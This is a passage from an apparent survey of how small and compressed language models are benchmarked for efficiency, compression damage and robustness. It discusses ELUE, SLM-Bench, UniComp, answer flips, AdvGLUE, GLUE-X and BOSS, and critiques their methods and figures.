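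ELUE's main score avoids this problem by comparing each model with a baseline, ElasticBERT, at equal FLOPs. Unlike an ordinary BERT model, which answers only after its last layer, ElasticBERT is trained to answer after any of its 12 layers. Testing it at each layer gives 12 pairs of FLOPs and scores on a dataset. Interpolating between them gives a curve, p_EB(f), which estimates ElasticBERT's score at f FLOPs.

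The formula suits models that stop early on easy questions, because a developer can adjust how readily they stop and so test them at several costs. Suppose a model has n settings, and setting i scores p_i with f_i operations. Its ELUE score on a dataset is:

(1/n) Σ [p_i − p_EB(f_i)]

This is the model's average lead over ElasticBERT at equal computation. The final score is the mean across the six datasets.

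Suppose a model scores 82, 88.5 and 90.5 at three settings, and ElasticBERT would score 80, 88 and 91 with the same numbers of operations. The model's leads are 2, 0.5 and −0.5 points, so its overall score is their average, 0.67. This is positive even though the model does worse than the baseline at the setting that uses the most operations. The formula does not specify which settings to include, so the developer could raise the score to 1.25 by leaving out the third.

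ElasticBERT is the baseline, so it scores 0 by definition, and most other models scored below it. TinyBERT got −2.20 and DistilBERT −2.55. RoBERTa-base got −2.22, although the full model has a slightly better average than the full ElasticBERT. Its score is probably low because it includes versions cut down to RoBERTa's first few layers, which perform much worse. Of the systems with results on all six datasets, an early-stopping version of ElasticBERT came closest to the baseline, at −0.08.

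The comparison showed that at least one smaller model scored lower than a simpler alternative while using more computation. A version of BERT-base with some of its attention heads (parts that relate words to each other) removed averaged 83.0 with 9.2 billion operations. Keeping only the first six layers of BERT-base gave 86.5 with 6.7 billion. A developer who compared the pruned model only with the full BERT-base would have missed this.

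ELUE is less useful for current small models. Running all 12 layers of ElasticBERT takes about 13 billion operations, so a model with billions of parameters would usually fall far beyond the end of the curve. Many of these models also generate text, which none of ELUE's six datasets tests.

### SLM-Bench and its medals

By 2025, "small" could mean up to about 7 billion parameters, around 20 times the size of BERT-large. Pham, Kieu and colleagues (2025) set that limit in *SLM-Bench*, which compares 15 models on 23 datasets, including maths problems, legal documents and restaurant descriptions. Six of its 11 metrics measure output quality, and the other five measure resource use: running time, FLOPs, price, energy and carbon dioxide emissions. The three best models on each metric for each dataset get gold, silver and bronze medals.

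Llama-3.2-1B won the most golds and GPT-Neo-1.3B came second. GPT-Neo's result is surprising because it is the oldest of the 15 models, dating from March 2021, and Pham and colleagues say it lags in correctness.

The mix of metrics may help explain it. Accuracy and F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers, apply to 20 datasets, making 40 contests. Four measures of generated text apply to the other three datasets, adding 12 contests, and the five resource metrics apply to all 23, adding 115. With one task per dataset, 115 of the 167 contests (69%) are about resources. GPT-Neo won more golds than any other model for computation and tied for second on consumption (price, energy and emissions).

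Some of these contests may also be duplicates. In an appendix, the running time, price, energy use and emissions for generating 1,000 tokens are proportional to one another across all 15 models, allowing for rounding. Each model costs about $1.58 an hour to run and uses about 0.13 kilowatt-hours in that time, so the energy figures add no information to the running times. If the same is true of the figures behind the medals, the fastest model on a dataset wins four gold medals for its speed alone.

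Those figures cover only fine-tuning. For most users, the cost of running a model matters more, because they may fine-tune it once and then use it thousands of times. Pham and colleagues make this point in their appendix, but the figures there are hard to trust. According to the appendix, Llama-3.2-1B needs 0.275 hours for 1,000 tokens on a server GPU, or about one token per second. Another table in the paper gives the model's speed as 1,350 tokens per second, and Lamouille and colleagues ran it at 2.6 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 4.

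Medals also don't show the size of each win. A model that halves energy use gets the same gold as one that cuts it by 1%. A user with a fixed budget would learn more from a plot of the actual scores against resource use.

### Tests on phones and small boards

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, studied more than 60 small models and found that the best outperformed 7-billion-parameter models on general tasks. But more accurate models are not always faster. Wang and colleagues ran three generations of Alibaba's Qwen model, each with about 0.5 billion parameters, on the Pixel phone. Between Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 17.1% to 41.6%, while speed fell from 22.8 to 17.3 tokens per second. Ranking models of similar size by accuracy alone would not show this loss of speed.

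Islam and colleagues compressed four models to about 4 bits per weight, then used a hardware meter to measure their energy use on three boards. The table shows the energy each model used to answer 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy on the Raspberry Pi 5 (%) | Energy on the Raspberry Pi 5 (Wh) | Energy on the Jetson Orin Nano's GPU (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
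| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.4 | 9.07 | 1.71 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 19.0 | 10.90 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.4 | 32.77 | 2.88 |
| Phi-3 mini 3.8B | 62.3 | 65.64 | 6.56 |

The choice of board mattered about as much as the choice of model. Phi-3 mini, the most accurate and most demanding of the four models, used less energy on the Jetson's GPU than Llama 3.2 did on the Raspberry Pi. Someone might reasonably reject Phi-3 mini for the Pi but still choose it for the Jetson.

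The study also ranks models by accuracy per watt-hour. This is a poor measure because a program that picked answers at random would use almost no energy and beat every model. On the Raspberry Pi, TinyLlama gets 1.7 points per watt-hour and Phi-3 mini gets 0.9, even though TinyLlama's accuracy is only 19.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing on questions with four options.

Lamouille and colleagues compared 25 models for a robot that helps students. They measured speed on the Raspberry Pi 4 and accuracy on 1,050 MMLU questions, and had GPT-4o-mini rate each model's answers to ten questions for how well they taught. On speed and MMLU accuracy, only three of the 25 are on the Pareto frontier:

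- Gemma3 0.27B, with 8.7 tokens per second and 20.2% accuracy
- Qwen3 0.6B, with 5.7 tokens per second and 42.3%
- Qwen3 1.7B, with 2.5 tokens per second and 57.2%

The first of these is also worse than guessing, so a model can be on the frontier without being useful. Which models are on the frontier depends on the qualities being compared. Gemma3 1B got only 24.0% on MMLU, but it had the highest teaching score, 8.5 out of 10, so it would be on a frontier that included teaching.

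The team picked Granite4 Tiny Hybrid as one of three models for the robot. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts, so it ran as fast as Qwen3 1.7B, at 2.5 tokens per second. It is not obvious why the team preferred it to Qwen3 1.7B, which had the same teaching score, did better on MMLU and took up a third of the storage. Granite may have used less energy, but the main results table omits energy use. The speeds come from single runs, so small differences could be noise.

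An assistant on a phone or home device may also need to call tools by writing commands that another program can carry out. In September 2026, Shahriar and Mastoi tested this with five models under 2 billion parameters. They wrote 100 prompts for five mock tools, such as a weather service and an email program. Each prompt included the tool's name and every value to pass to it, so the task was mostly to copy these into the right format. Each model answered all the prompts twice, once by always choosing the most likely next token and once with some randomness.

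| Model | Correct calls, likeliest token (%) | Correct calls, with randomness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 72 | 32 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | 0 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0 | 0 |

These rates depend on a clean-up step that extracts the command from any surrounding text. Without it, only 5 of the 1,000 outputs were valid JSON, the required format. Averages also hid some consistent failures. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always chose the most likely token, it got every calculation, email and to-do request right but every weather request wrong.

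The smaller Qwen model seems to offer a good trade-off between accuracy and speed when run without randomness. It was three points less accurate than the larger one and took about a third of the time to generate up to 50 tokens, 10.6 seconds against 30.8. But these times come from three prompts on an unidentified processor, and Shahriar and Mastoi did not test any phone or small board. They also ran the models without the compression that a developer would probably use on such a device.

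Phi-1.5 scored zero on the tool-calling test, but it came third in SLM-Bench and was recommended there for low-power devices. SLM-Bench fine-tunes each model before testing it, while the tool-calling test does not. Some of the weaker models had not been trained to follow instructions, and TinyLlama was not given the chat format used in its training. The tool-calling results therefore show how these models behave as downloaded, and fine-tuning might improve those results considerably.

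### Whether any of these is a standard

Compact models have no standard efficiency benchmark that most developers report. Pham and colleagues presented SLM-Bench in 2025 as the first benchmark of its kind, without citing EfficientQA, SustaiNLP or ELUE. Two 2026 studies, one by Lamouille and colleagues and the other by Shahriar and Mastoi, cite neither ELUE nor SLM-Bench, and each uses its own procedure. Developers of small encoders share a benchmark, GLUE, but it does not measure efficiency. Newer suites that score efficiency, such as UniComp for compressed models, add more scales without replacing the old ones.

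These studies' results are not comparable even when they use the same test. Llama 3.2 1B scored 39.4% on MMLU in the study by Islam and colleagues and 19.0% in the one by Lamouille and colleagues. The two teams used different subjects, prompts and levels of compression. Combining accuracy from one study with energy use from the other could therefore mislead readers about the model.

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a standard benchmark for hardware. Chip and server makers use it to compare how fast their systems run a given model at a required accuracy, and they can also submit power measurements. Its main comparisons fix the model, so they help buyers choose a machine but not a compact model.

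Energy ratings come closer to what users of compact models need. AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face and its partners launched in 2025, gives models one to five stars for the energy they use on a particular task, all tested on the same type of GPU. The scheme is voluntary, and neither of the 2026 device studies uses it. The stars do not reflect answer quality, and the tests run on data-centre GPUs, although the Raspberry Pi and Jetson results suggest that energy use on one kind of hardware is a poor guide to use on another.

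## What compression damages that common tests do not show

Developers often make a compact model by compressing a large one, and they usually want it to behave like the original. Efficiency measurements, such as those behind SLM-Bench's medals, show what resources compression saves. The damage is harder to detect because developers tend to check compressed models with the kinds of test on which those models do best.

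### Three ways to shrink a model

Pruning removes weights or sets them to zero. In unstructured pruning, the zeros can fall anywhere. Wanda, a widely used method, scores each weight by its size and the typical strength of the signal passing through it, then zeroes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Ordinary software still stores and multiplies scattered zeros, so unstructured pruning may save almost no memory or time. The stricter 2:4 pattern zeroes two weights in every block of four, and some GPUs can use this pattern to run faster. Structured pruning removes whole layers or channels, so it does make the model smaller.

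Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so most weights must be rounded to a nearby value. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error. AWQ protects the weights that matter most to a layer's output. Both leave the activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) at 16 bits, while SmoothQuant usually stores weights and activations in 8 bits.

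These pruning and quantization methods all need calibration data, a small sample of text that the developer runs through the model to see how its weights are used.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one. To reduce training, developers now often cut down the larger model and use the result as the student. NVIDIA's Minitron does this to Llama, Meta's family of open models, either by removing half the layers (Minitron-Depth) or by making the layers narrower (Minitron-Width).

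### The usual checks

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens a probability of pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The test is easy to set up because it needs ordinary text, not labelled answers. Researchers commonly use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

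Compression can change a model's predictions without changing its perplexity, because the changes can cancel out, as Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. If a model gives two tokens in a text a probability of 0.25 each, and compression changes these to 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4 before and after, even though both predictions have changed a lot. *POP* (2026), which introduces a pruning method, reports WikiText perplexity alongside question answering and text generation, and wrongly treats low perplexity as a sign that the pruned model's predictions are still close to the original's.

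The other common check is a set of multiple-choice questions about facts and everyday situations. The evaluator usually compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, so the model does not have to write an answer.

*LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) made such comparisons more systematic by testing seven pruning and quantization methods under the same conditions. It also measured speed, memory use and the resources needed for compression. But almost all of its 11 datasets are multiple-choice or classification tasks, including AdvGLUE for robustness. It did not test distillation, mathematics or programming.

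Their results seem to show that pruning harms knowledge more than "inference ability". With half the weights removed by Wanda, models scored 83.3 for knowledge and 90.2 for inference, where 100 means no loss. But one of the inference tasks is GLUE's QNLI, a two-way choice on which Llama 3 8B kept nearly all of its score because it was already near chance, with 50.9% before pruning and 50.6% after.

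### UniComp's retention scores

A broader comparison by von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, gives the opposite result. It covers seven techniques (Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant, Minitron and another distillation method, Low-Rank Clone) and more than 40 datasets. For each ability, the retention score is the average ratio of the compressed model's result to the original's:

retention = (100/N) Σ (compressed score on task i / original score on task i)

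The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning removed half the weights, in no fixed pattern. The table lists GPTQ and AWQ as 4-bit and SmoothQuant as 8-bit.

| Method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| GPTQ | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| AWQ | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
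| SmoothQuant | 97.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| Minitron-Depth | 92.3 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Minitron-Width | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |

Every compression method preserved knowledge better than reasoning. With Wanda, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Quantization did the least damage overall, even though 4-bit storage cut the model's size by almost two thirds. Unstructured pruning saved no memory and hardly any time.

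On reasoning tests, the model compressed with GPTQ kept 93% of its GSM8K score but only 66% of its score on MATH-500, which has harder problems. GPTQ's 89.4 on the instruction-following test reflects a difference of nine of the 300 prompts, which could easily be noise.

UniComp's scores on six knowledge datasets match Yang and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, to the second decimal place. This is true of the uncompressed model, both pruned versions, and the versions quantized with GPTQ and AWQ, for which Yang and colleagues used 8 bits in that experiment. The 99.9% in the knowledge column is therefore probably not a 4-bit result for Llama 3.1, and the 83.7% and 40.2% for Wanda may describe two different models.

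The main finding doesn't depend on those figures, however. Llama-3.2-3B, whose scores have no such overlap, kept 88.2% of its knowledge score and 43.0% of its reasoning score under Wanda, and 99.1% and 89.0% under GPTQ.

Retention scores can also be inflated by guessing. Wanda's 40.2 for reasoning is the average of about 25 on GSM8K, 25 on MATH-500 and 70 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The pruned model's retention score on GPQA-Diamond was 70 even though it got only 23.3% of the questions right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate from every multiple-choice score and counting GPQA-Diamond as zero reduces knowledge retention to about 72 and reasoning retention to about 17. The gap between them is therefore, if anything, larger than UniComp reports.

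The "multilingual and cultural" score also combines two tests in equal parts, Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test in many languages, and BBQ, an English test of social bias. SmoothQuant's low score of 81.9 is mostly due to BBQ. On Global-MMLU-Lite alone, pruning with Wanda preserved 84% of the English score and 62% of the Bengali score. But GPTQ preserved 90% in English and 98% in Bengali, so compression does not always do more damage in other languages than in English.

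### Recognising an answer and producing one

UniComp compares knowledge with reasoning using tests that also differ in format. Its knowledge tests are all multiple-choice, while GSM8K and MATH-500 require the model to write out a solution. Pruning might therefore damage writing in general more than reasoning in particular.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, isolated the effect of answer format by asking the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and tested it on questions about short passages in nine languages. Of the English questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model got 12% right only when it could choose from a list. The figure was 39% for Swahili and 50% for Bengali. Relative to the accuracy each format had to lose, the drop was about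 four times as large for written answers as for multiple choice.

In these cases the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, so the model had not lost the answer completely. With one solved example in the prompt, pruning lowered accuracy in Swahili by 5.5 points instead of 23.5.

Some of the loss may be due to strict marking, since an answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues call the second answer incorrect, but it is only less precise. A solved example could help partly because it shows the model how specific to be.

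Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that a user would notice. Whether they do depends on model size, at least among Qwen3 models. Pruning the 8B and 14B versions lowered multiple-choice accuracy by at most 2% but made written answers worse. In the smaller versions, pruning hurt multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as written answers, so multiple-choice tests would have revealed the damage.

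### Safety, fairness and privacy

UniComp also includes 30 datasets on reliability, which von Rad and colleagues used to check whether compressed models that kept their performance also kept their reliability. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, scores for truthfulness, robustness and ethics had rank correlations with performance between 0.73 and 0.90. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the combinations in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) The correlations were weaker for fairness (0.36), privacy (0.33) and safety (−0.04).

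With so few combinations, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the results don't rule out a modest link between performance and fairness or privacy. They show no sign of a link between performance and safety.

GPTQ barely changed Llama's knowledge score but reduced its safety score to 84.4% of the original. Wanda severely damaged Llama's reasoning but left its safety score at 100.7% of the original. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. A badly damaged model might do well on the first two partly because it is less able to help anyone, though UniComp does not test this explanation.

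The jailbreak results need particular caution. An automatic classifier graded the answers, and it agreed with a human on only 61.5% of the jailbreak responses the team checked. In one case it labelled a refusal as harmful because the model had written it with numbers in place of letters, as the prompt demanded.

The effects also differed between Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the average retention for the seven pruning and quantization set-ups used on both models, including the 2:4 versions.

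| Model | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 79.2 | 90.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.5 | 71.3 | 102.2 |

Von Rad and colleagues write that Qwen held up better than Llama on every aspect of reliability except safety, but these averages contradict that for fairness. The averages also hide large differences between methods. AWQ kept 67.5% of Llama's fairness score and 102.6% of Qwen's, so a developer could not safely predict one model's result from the other's.

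### The same accuracy from different answers

Even on an ordinary multiple-choice test, a compressed model can match the original's accuracy while answering many questions differently. Dutta and colleagues counted "flips", questions whose answers change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. Six quantization set-ups changed average accuracy by no more than about 2% across seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

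Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 5% of the right answers (30) and 15% of the wrong ones (60). If 24 of those 60 become correct, accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.4%, although 54 answers have switched between right and wrong.

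In principle, the hidden change could be much larger. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. For two models that score 60%, that is between 20% and 60%.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) analyzed 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of flipped questions was 12%. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Newer compressed models had about a third as many flips as the community-made ones from 2023, but their accuracy changes were also about a third as large.

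Flips also determine how large a test has to be. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally accurate models are within m of each other, Singh calculates that a test needs about this many questions, where d is the share that flip:

n ≈ 6.18 d / m²

For a margin of two percentage points, a typical comparison on MMLU needs 2,164 questions. One comparison of GPTQ and AWQ on GSM8K would need 2,730, more than twice as many as the test set contains. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of the researchers making these claims had stated in advance what difference they would count as negligible.

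Some flips are corrections, but Dutta and colleagues argue that flips still matter because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement. They also had GPT-4 rate longer answers to 80 two-part questions. All six quantized versions of Llama-2-70B scored lower than the original, by 3% to 8%. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the team attributes to noise in GPT-4's ratings.

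Some flips may also have nothing to do with compression. As a control, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and question orders and counts how many answers change.

An alternative is to compare the original and compressed models' predictions directly. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, did this for 802 altered copies of 19 models, counting how often the most likely next token changed. The best guide to this count was total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A total variation of 0.05 meant that roughly 5% of the top choices had changed. Developers more often report KL divergence, another measure of the difference between predictions, but the same KL value could correspond to very different numbers of changed tokens depending on the model and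 text. Neither measure shows whether the new choices are worse than the original ones.

### Calibration data, model family and degree of compression

A result for one compressed model may not hold for another made by the same method, partly because the calibration data can differ. SparseGPT, a pruning method, normally uses general web text. When von Rad and colleagues replaced it with maths and science questions, the pruned Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55.0%. The new data included GSM8K training questions, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. With AWQ, a quantization method, the same change of data cut Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, from 79.6% to 54.7%.

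Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ in eight combinations of model and test, and in five of them, using a different calibration sample from the same source changed which method scored higher. When Wen and colleagues calibrated Wanda on nine languages instead of only English, accuracy improved in both formats, but the gap between them stayed the same.

The model family also makes a large difference. Wanda kept 79.2% of Qwen-2.5-7B's reasoning score, about twice the share it kept of Llama's, and GPTQ kept 99.1% of Qwen's. But Wanda still reduced Qwen's MATH-500 accuracy from 75.6% to 42.6%. UniComp's main results cover only these two models, so they can't show why one is more resilient.

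Compression usually damages smaller models more. On GSM8K, pruning with Wanda reduced Qwen3-0.6B's score from 41.3% to 4.8%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 89.3% to 79.0%. The trend has exceptions that look more like technical faults than effects of size. For example, SparseGPT reduced Qwen3-32B's score to 0.8%, while Wanda slightly raised the model's original score.

How damage grows with compression is less clear, because UniComp's main tests use only one pruning level, 50%. The pattern of pruning matters at that level. Under the 2:4 pattern, Wanda kept only 61.1% of Llama's knowledge score and 30.7% of its reasoning score. In a side experiment that removed just 9.6% of Llama's weights, from one part of the model at a time, reasoning retention fell to between 10% and 21%. That is much worse than when half the weights were removed from the whole model, and UniComp does not explain why.

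## Testing robustness with misleading and unfamiliar data

Full-size models can also lose accuracy sharply when text differs from their training data. Researchers test for this with inputs altered or written to mislead the model, such as a film review with its most important word misspelled. They also test with ordinary text from a new source, such as restaurant reviews for a model trained on film reviews. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats these as separate lines of research, called adversarial robustness and domain generalization, alongside a third on biases in datasets.

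The distinction matters because a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. People try to fool spam filters, while a program that reads contracts mostly has to handle unfamiliar wording.

### Forerunners

CheckList, from 2020, borrows the idea of unit testing from software engineering. It breaks a task into skills, such as handling negation or the order of events, and tests each one separately. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, describe its three types of test: simple examples that any competent model should get right, small changes that should not affect the answer, and changes that should. (Later rewording tests, such as Brittlebench, also rely on changes that should not affect the answer.)

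Gupta and colleagues ran CheckList on 19 models they had fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions on Quora. All scored above 89% on the standard test set, but one got only 51% on CheckList, and none reached 95% on even half of the individual tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score.

ANLI, introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), is an entailment dataset of statements that workers wrote to mislead a model. Other people checked that the statements had a clear answer. The target model was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, with extra training each time on the examples from earlier rounds. Dynabench later provided a permanent platform for this method.

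TextFlint and Robustness Gym are toolkits that alter existing test questions automatically. They take little effort to run on any dataset, but some alterations change the right answer without changing the answer key. A model that then answers correctly is marked wrong, so it looks less robust than it is. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which as few as 65.5% of altered sentences were still valid.

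### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE to combine these approaches in one benchmark with checked answers. It covers five GLUE tasks: classifying film reviews (SST-2), spotting duplicate questions (QQP), and three forms of entailment (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). A model is trained on the ordinary GLUE data and then tested on 4,978 misleading questions. The questions are secret, so developers upload the model itself.

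The questions come from 14 attack methods. Five change individual words, using typing errors ("fo01ish"), near-synonyms, words that BERT suggests for the context, substitutes from a knowledge base, or a mixture of these. Three change the grammatical structure of a sentence. Two add a distraction, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The other four are collections of examples written by people or made from handmade templates, including parts of ANLI and CheckList.

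The word and grammar attacks search for a change that makes a model answer wrongly. The team ran them against a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. Software kept an altered example only if all three models got it wrong, and discarded word attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, which was kept if at least four of them gave the original label.

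These filters removed about 90% of the examples. The paper's breakdown does not support its abstract's claim that this 90% changed the meaning or misled human readers. The automatic stage removed between 60% and 80% of the examples because they did not fool all three models or changed too many words, and a sentence that fails to fool RoBERTa may still be valid. The attack methods still did poorly in the human check, where people rejected roughly 50–70% of the examples they saw, some because they disagreed about the answer and others because the answer had changed.

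A few of the surviving examples are also debatable. One replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about which strangers have most influenced your life, yet it is still labeled a duplicate of a question about influence.

The table gives average scores for the six standard models that the team tested.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.67 | 60.86 |
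| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5-Large | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| BERT-Large | 85.76 | 33.68 |

Training methods designed to make models more robust helped little. The best of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's score from 50.21 to 53.71, and another, InfoBERT, lowered it to 46.04.

ELECTRA lost more than half of its score. On the matched half of MNLI it got 14.6% right, although picking one of the three labels at random would get about 33%. The score is so low because of how the team chose the questions. About two thirds of the test (3,218 questions) comes from the word and grammar attacks, and BERT and RoBERTa had already got these examples wrong. The score of 41.69 therefore shows that ELECTRA tends to fail where those models fail, but it doesn't estimate how often ELECTRA would answer correctly despite a typing error or an odd synonym.

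### Whether the selection is fair

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) had already objected to this way of choosing questions. They argued that a model can rank first because its mistakes differ from the attacked model's, even if it doesn't make fewer. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 20 of those errors in common. A test made of A's 100 errors gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 80%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Selection can also remove whatever the attacked model already does well, even if it is an essential part of the task.

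Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used a filtering program to remove the questions that a given model found easy from four ordinary datasets. They did this with each of 18 models, and each time ranked all 18 on the remaining questions. The ranking changed depending on which model was used for filtering. Nearly every model fell several places on the questions filtered with itself, except the weakest ones, which had no room to fall. Filtering with stronger models also left more questions on which the original human labellers had disagreed.

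Their ANLI results suggest the same thing, but the evidence is weaker. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds that workers had written to fool it, while most other models scored at chance and the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets for ANLI, so Phang and colleagues did not draw a firm conclusion.

Wang, Xu and colleagues respond that the AdvGLUE examples also mislead models of other designs, and point out that ELECTRA did even worse than RoBERTa, which they had attacked. This shows that the questions are hard for ELECTRA, but it doesn't establish that the ranking is fair. The table gives them some further support. BERT came last and RoBERTa fourth on both GLUE and AdvGLUE, so neither lost a place because of its part in the selection. But ELECTRA dropped from first to fifth and T5 rose from fifth to third, and a test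 built by attacking T5 might have reversed this. Settling whether the ranking is fair would take a second AdvGLUE, built by attacking different models.

### GLUE-X: the same tasks with text from elsewhere

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept GLUE's training data for eight tasks but tested models on 15 datasets from other sources. Models trained on the short film-review extracts in SST-2 must classify reviews from Amazon, Yelp, Flipkart and IMDb, while those trained to spot duplicate questions on Quora must recognise paraphrases in news stories and tweets.

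The benchmark covers 21 models. Nineteen were fine-tuned, and their average score fell by about 20% in relative terms between familiar and unfamiliar data. ELECTRA-Large, the best model on both, fell from 89.18 to 74.62, a drop of 14.6 points or 16.3%. The smallest GPT-2 model had the largest drop, 22.9%. The team reported GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 separately because they were prompted instead of fine-tuned.

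ELECTRA's result on GLUE-X is striking because it did so badly on AdvGLUE. The three other models in both tests, T5-Large, RoBERTa-Large and BERT-Large, rank in that order each time, but ELECTRA is ahead of all three on GLUE-X and behind two of them on AdvGLUE. Perhaps ELECTRA copes well with new sources and badly with deliberate tricks, or perhaps AdvGLUE happens to be unfair to it, but the two benchmarks cannot show which explanation is correct.

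People also did worse on the new datasets. Annotators who had seen instructions and a few examples from the familiar data averaged 80.14, compared with 87.10 for people on GLUE. Some of the new datasets are therefore probably harder or follow different labelling rules, which probably also explains part of the drop in the models' scores. For example, the rule for labelling two questions as duplicates may differ from the rule for labelling two news sentences as paraphrases.

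The average human score is 5.5 points above ELECTRA's, but nearly half of that lead comes from the grammar task, where people scored 58.98 and ELECTRA scored 37.85. ELECTRA scored higher than people on film and product reviews, 94.67 to 92.36. The human scores for three other tasks were still provisional.

The average drop in score depends on which datasets are included. Gupta and colleagues collected pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, and used 101 of the pairs to test their 19 models. For 14 pairs with ordinary text from a new source, at least one model scored over 90% on the familiar data and lost no more than three points on the new data, so those pairs are now of little use for testing robustness. Many others were still hard, including almost all of those for recognising paraphrases and checking claims.

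### BOSS and the choice of new data

Datasets with different names may contain similar text. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticised GLUE-X for choosing its datasets mainly by popularity, and built BOSS using explicit selection rules. BOSS covers five tasks, which are classifying opinions, detecting toxic comments, judging entailment, finding names, and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one large dataset for training and three new ones for testing. They judged the candidates by how similar their text was to the training data and by how far a fine-tuned model's score fell.

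The similarity check addresses a real weakness in earlier suites. The performance check is more questionable, because if BOSS favours datasets on which fine-tuned models do badly, their poor results on it are partly guaranteed, much as with AdvGLUE.

BOSS and GLUE-X both mix ordinary text from new sources with data built to mislead models. BOSS includes ANLI and a set of altered toxic comments called AdvCivil. GLUE-X includes HANS, whose examples mislead models that treat shared words as proof of entailment.

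The table shows some of the BOSS results for classifying opinions. The small model is T5-base, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. The large model is OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose prompt included a few Amazon reviews.

| Test data | Fine-tuned T5-base | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (familiar) | 90.94 | 84.60 |
| DynaSent | 47.38 | 74.88 |
| SemEval | 49.90 | 68.88 |
| SST | 75.16 | 77.23 |

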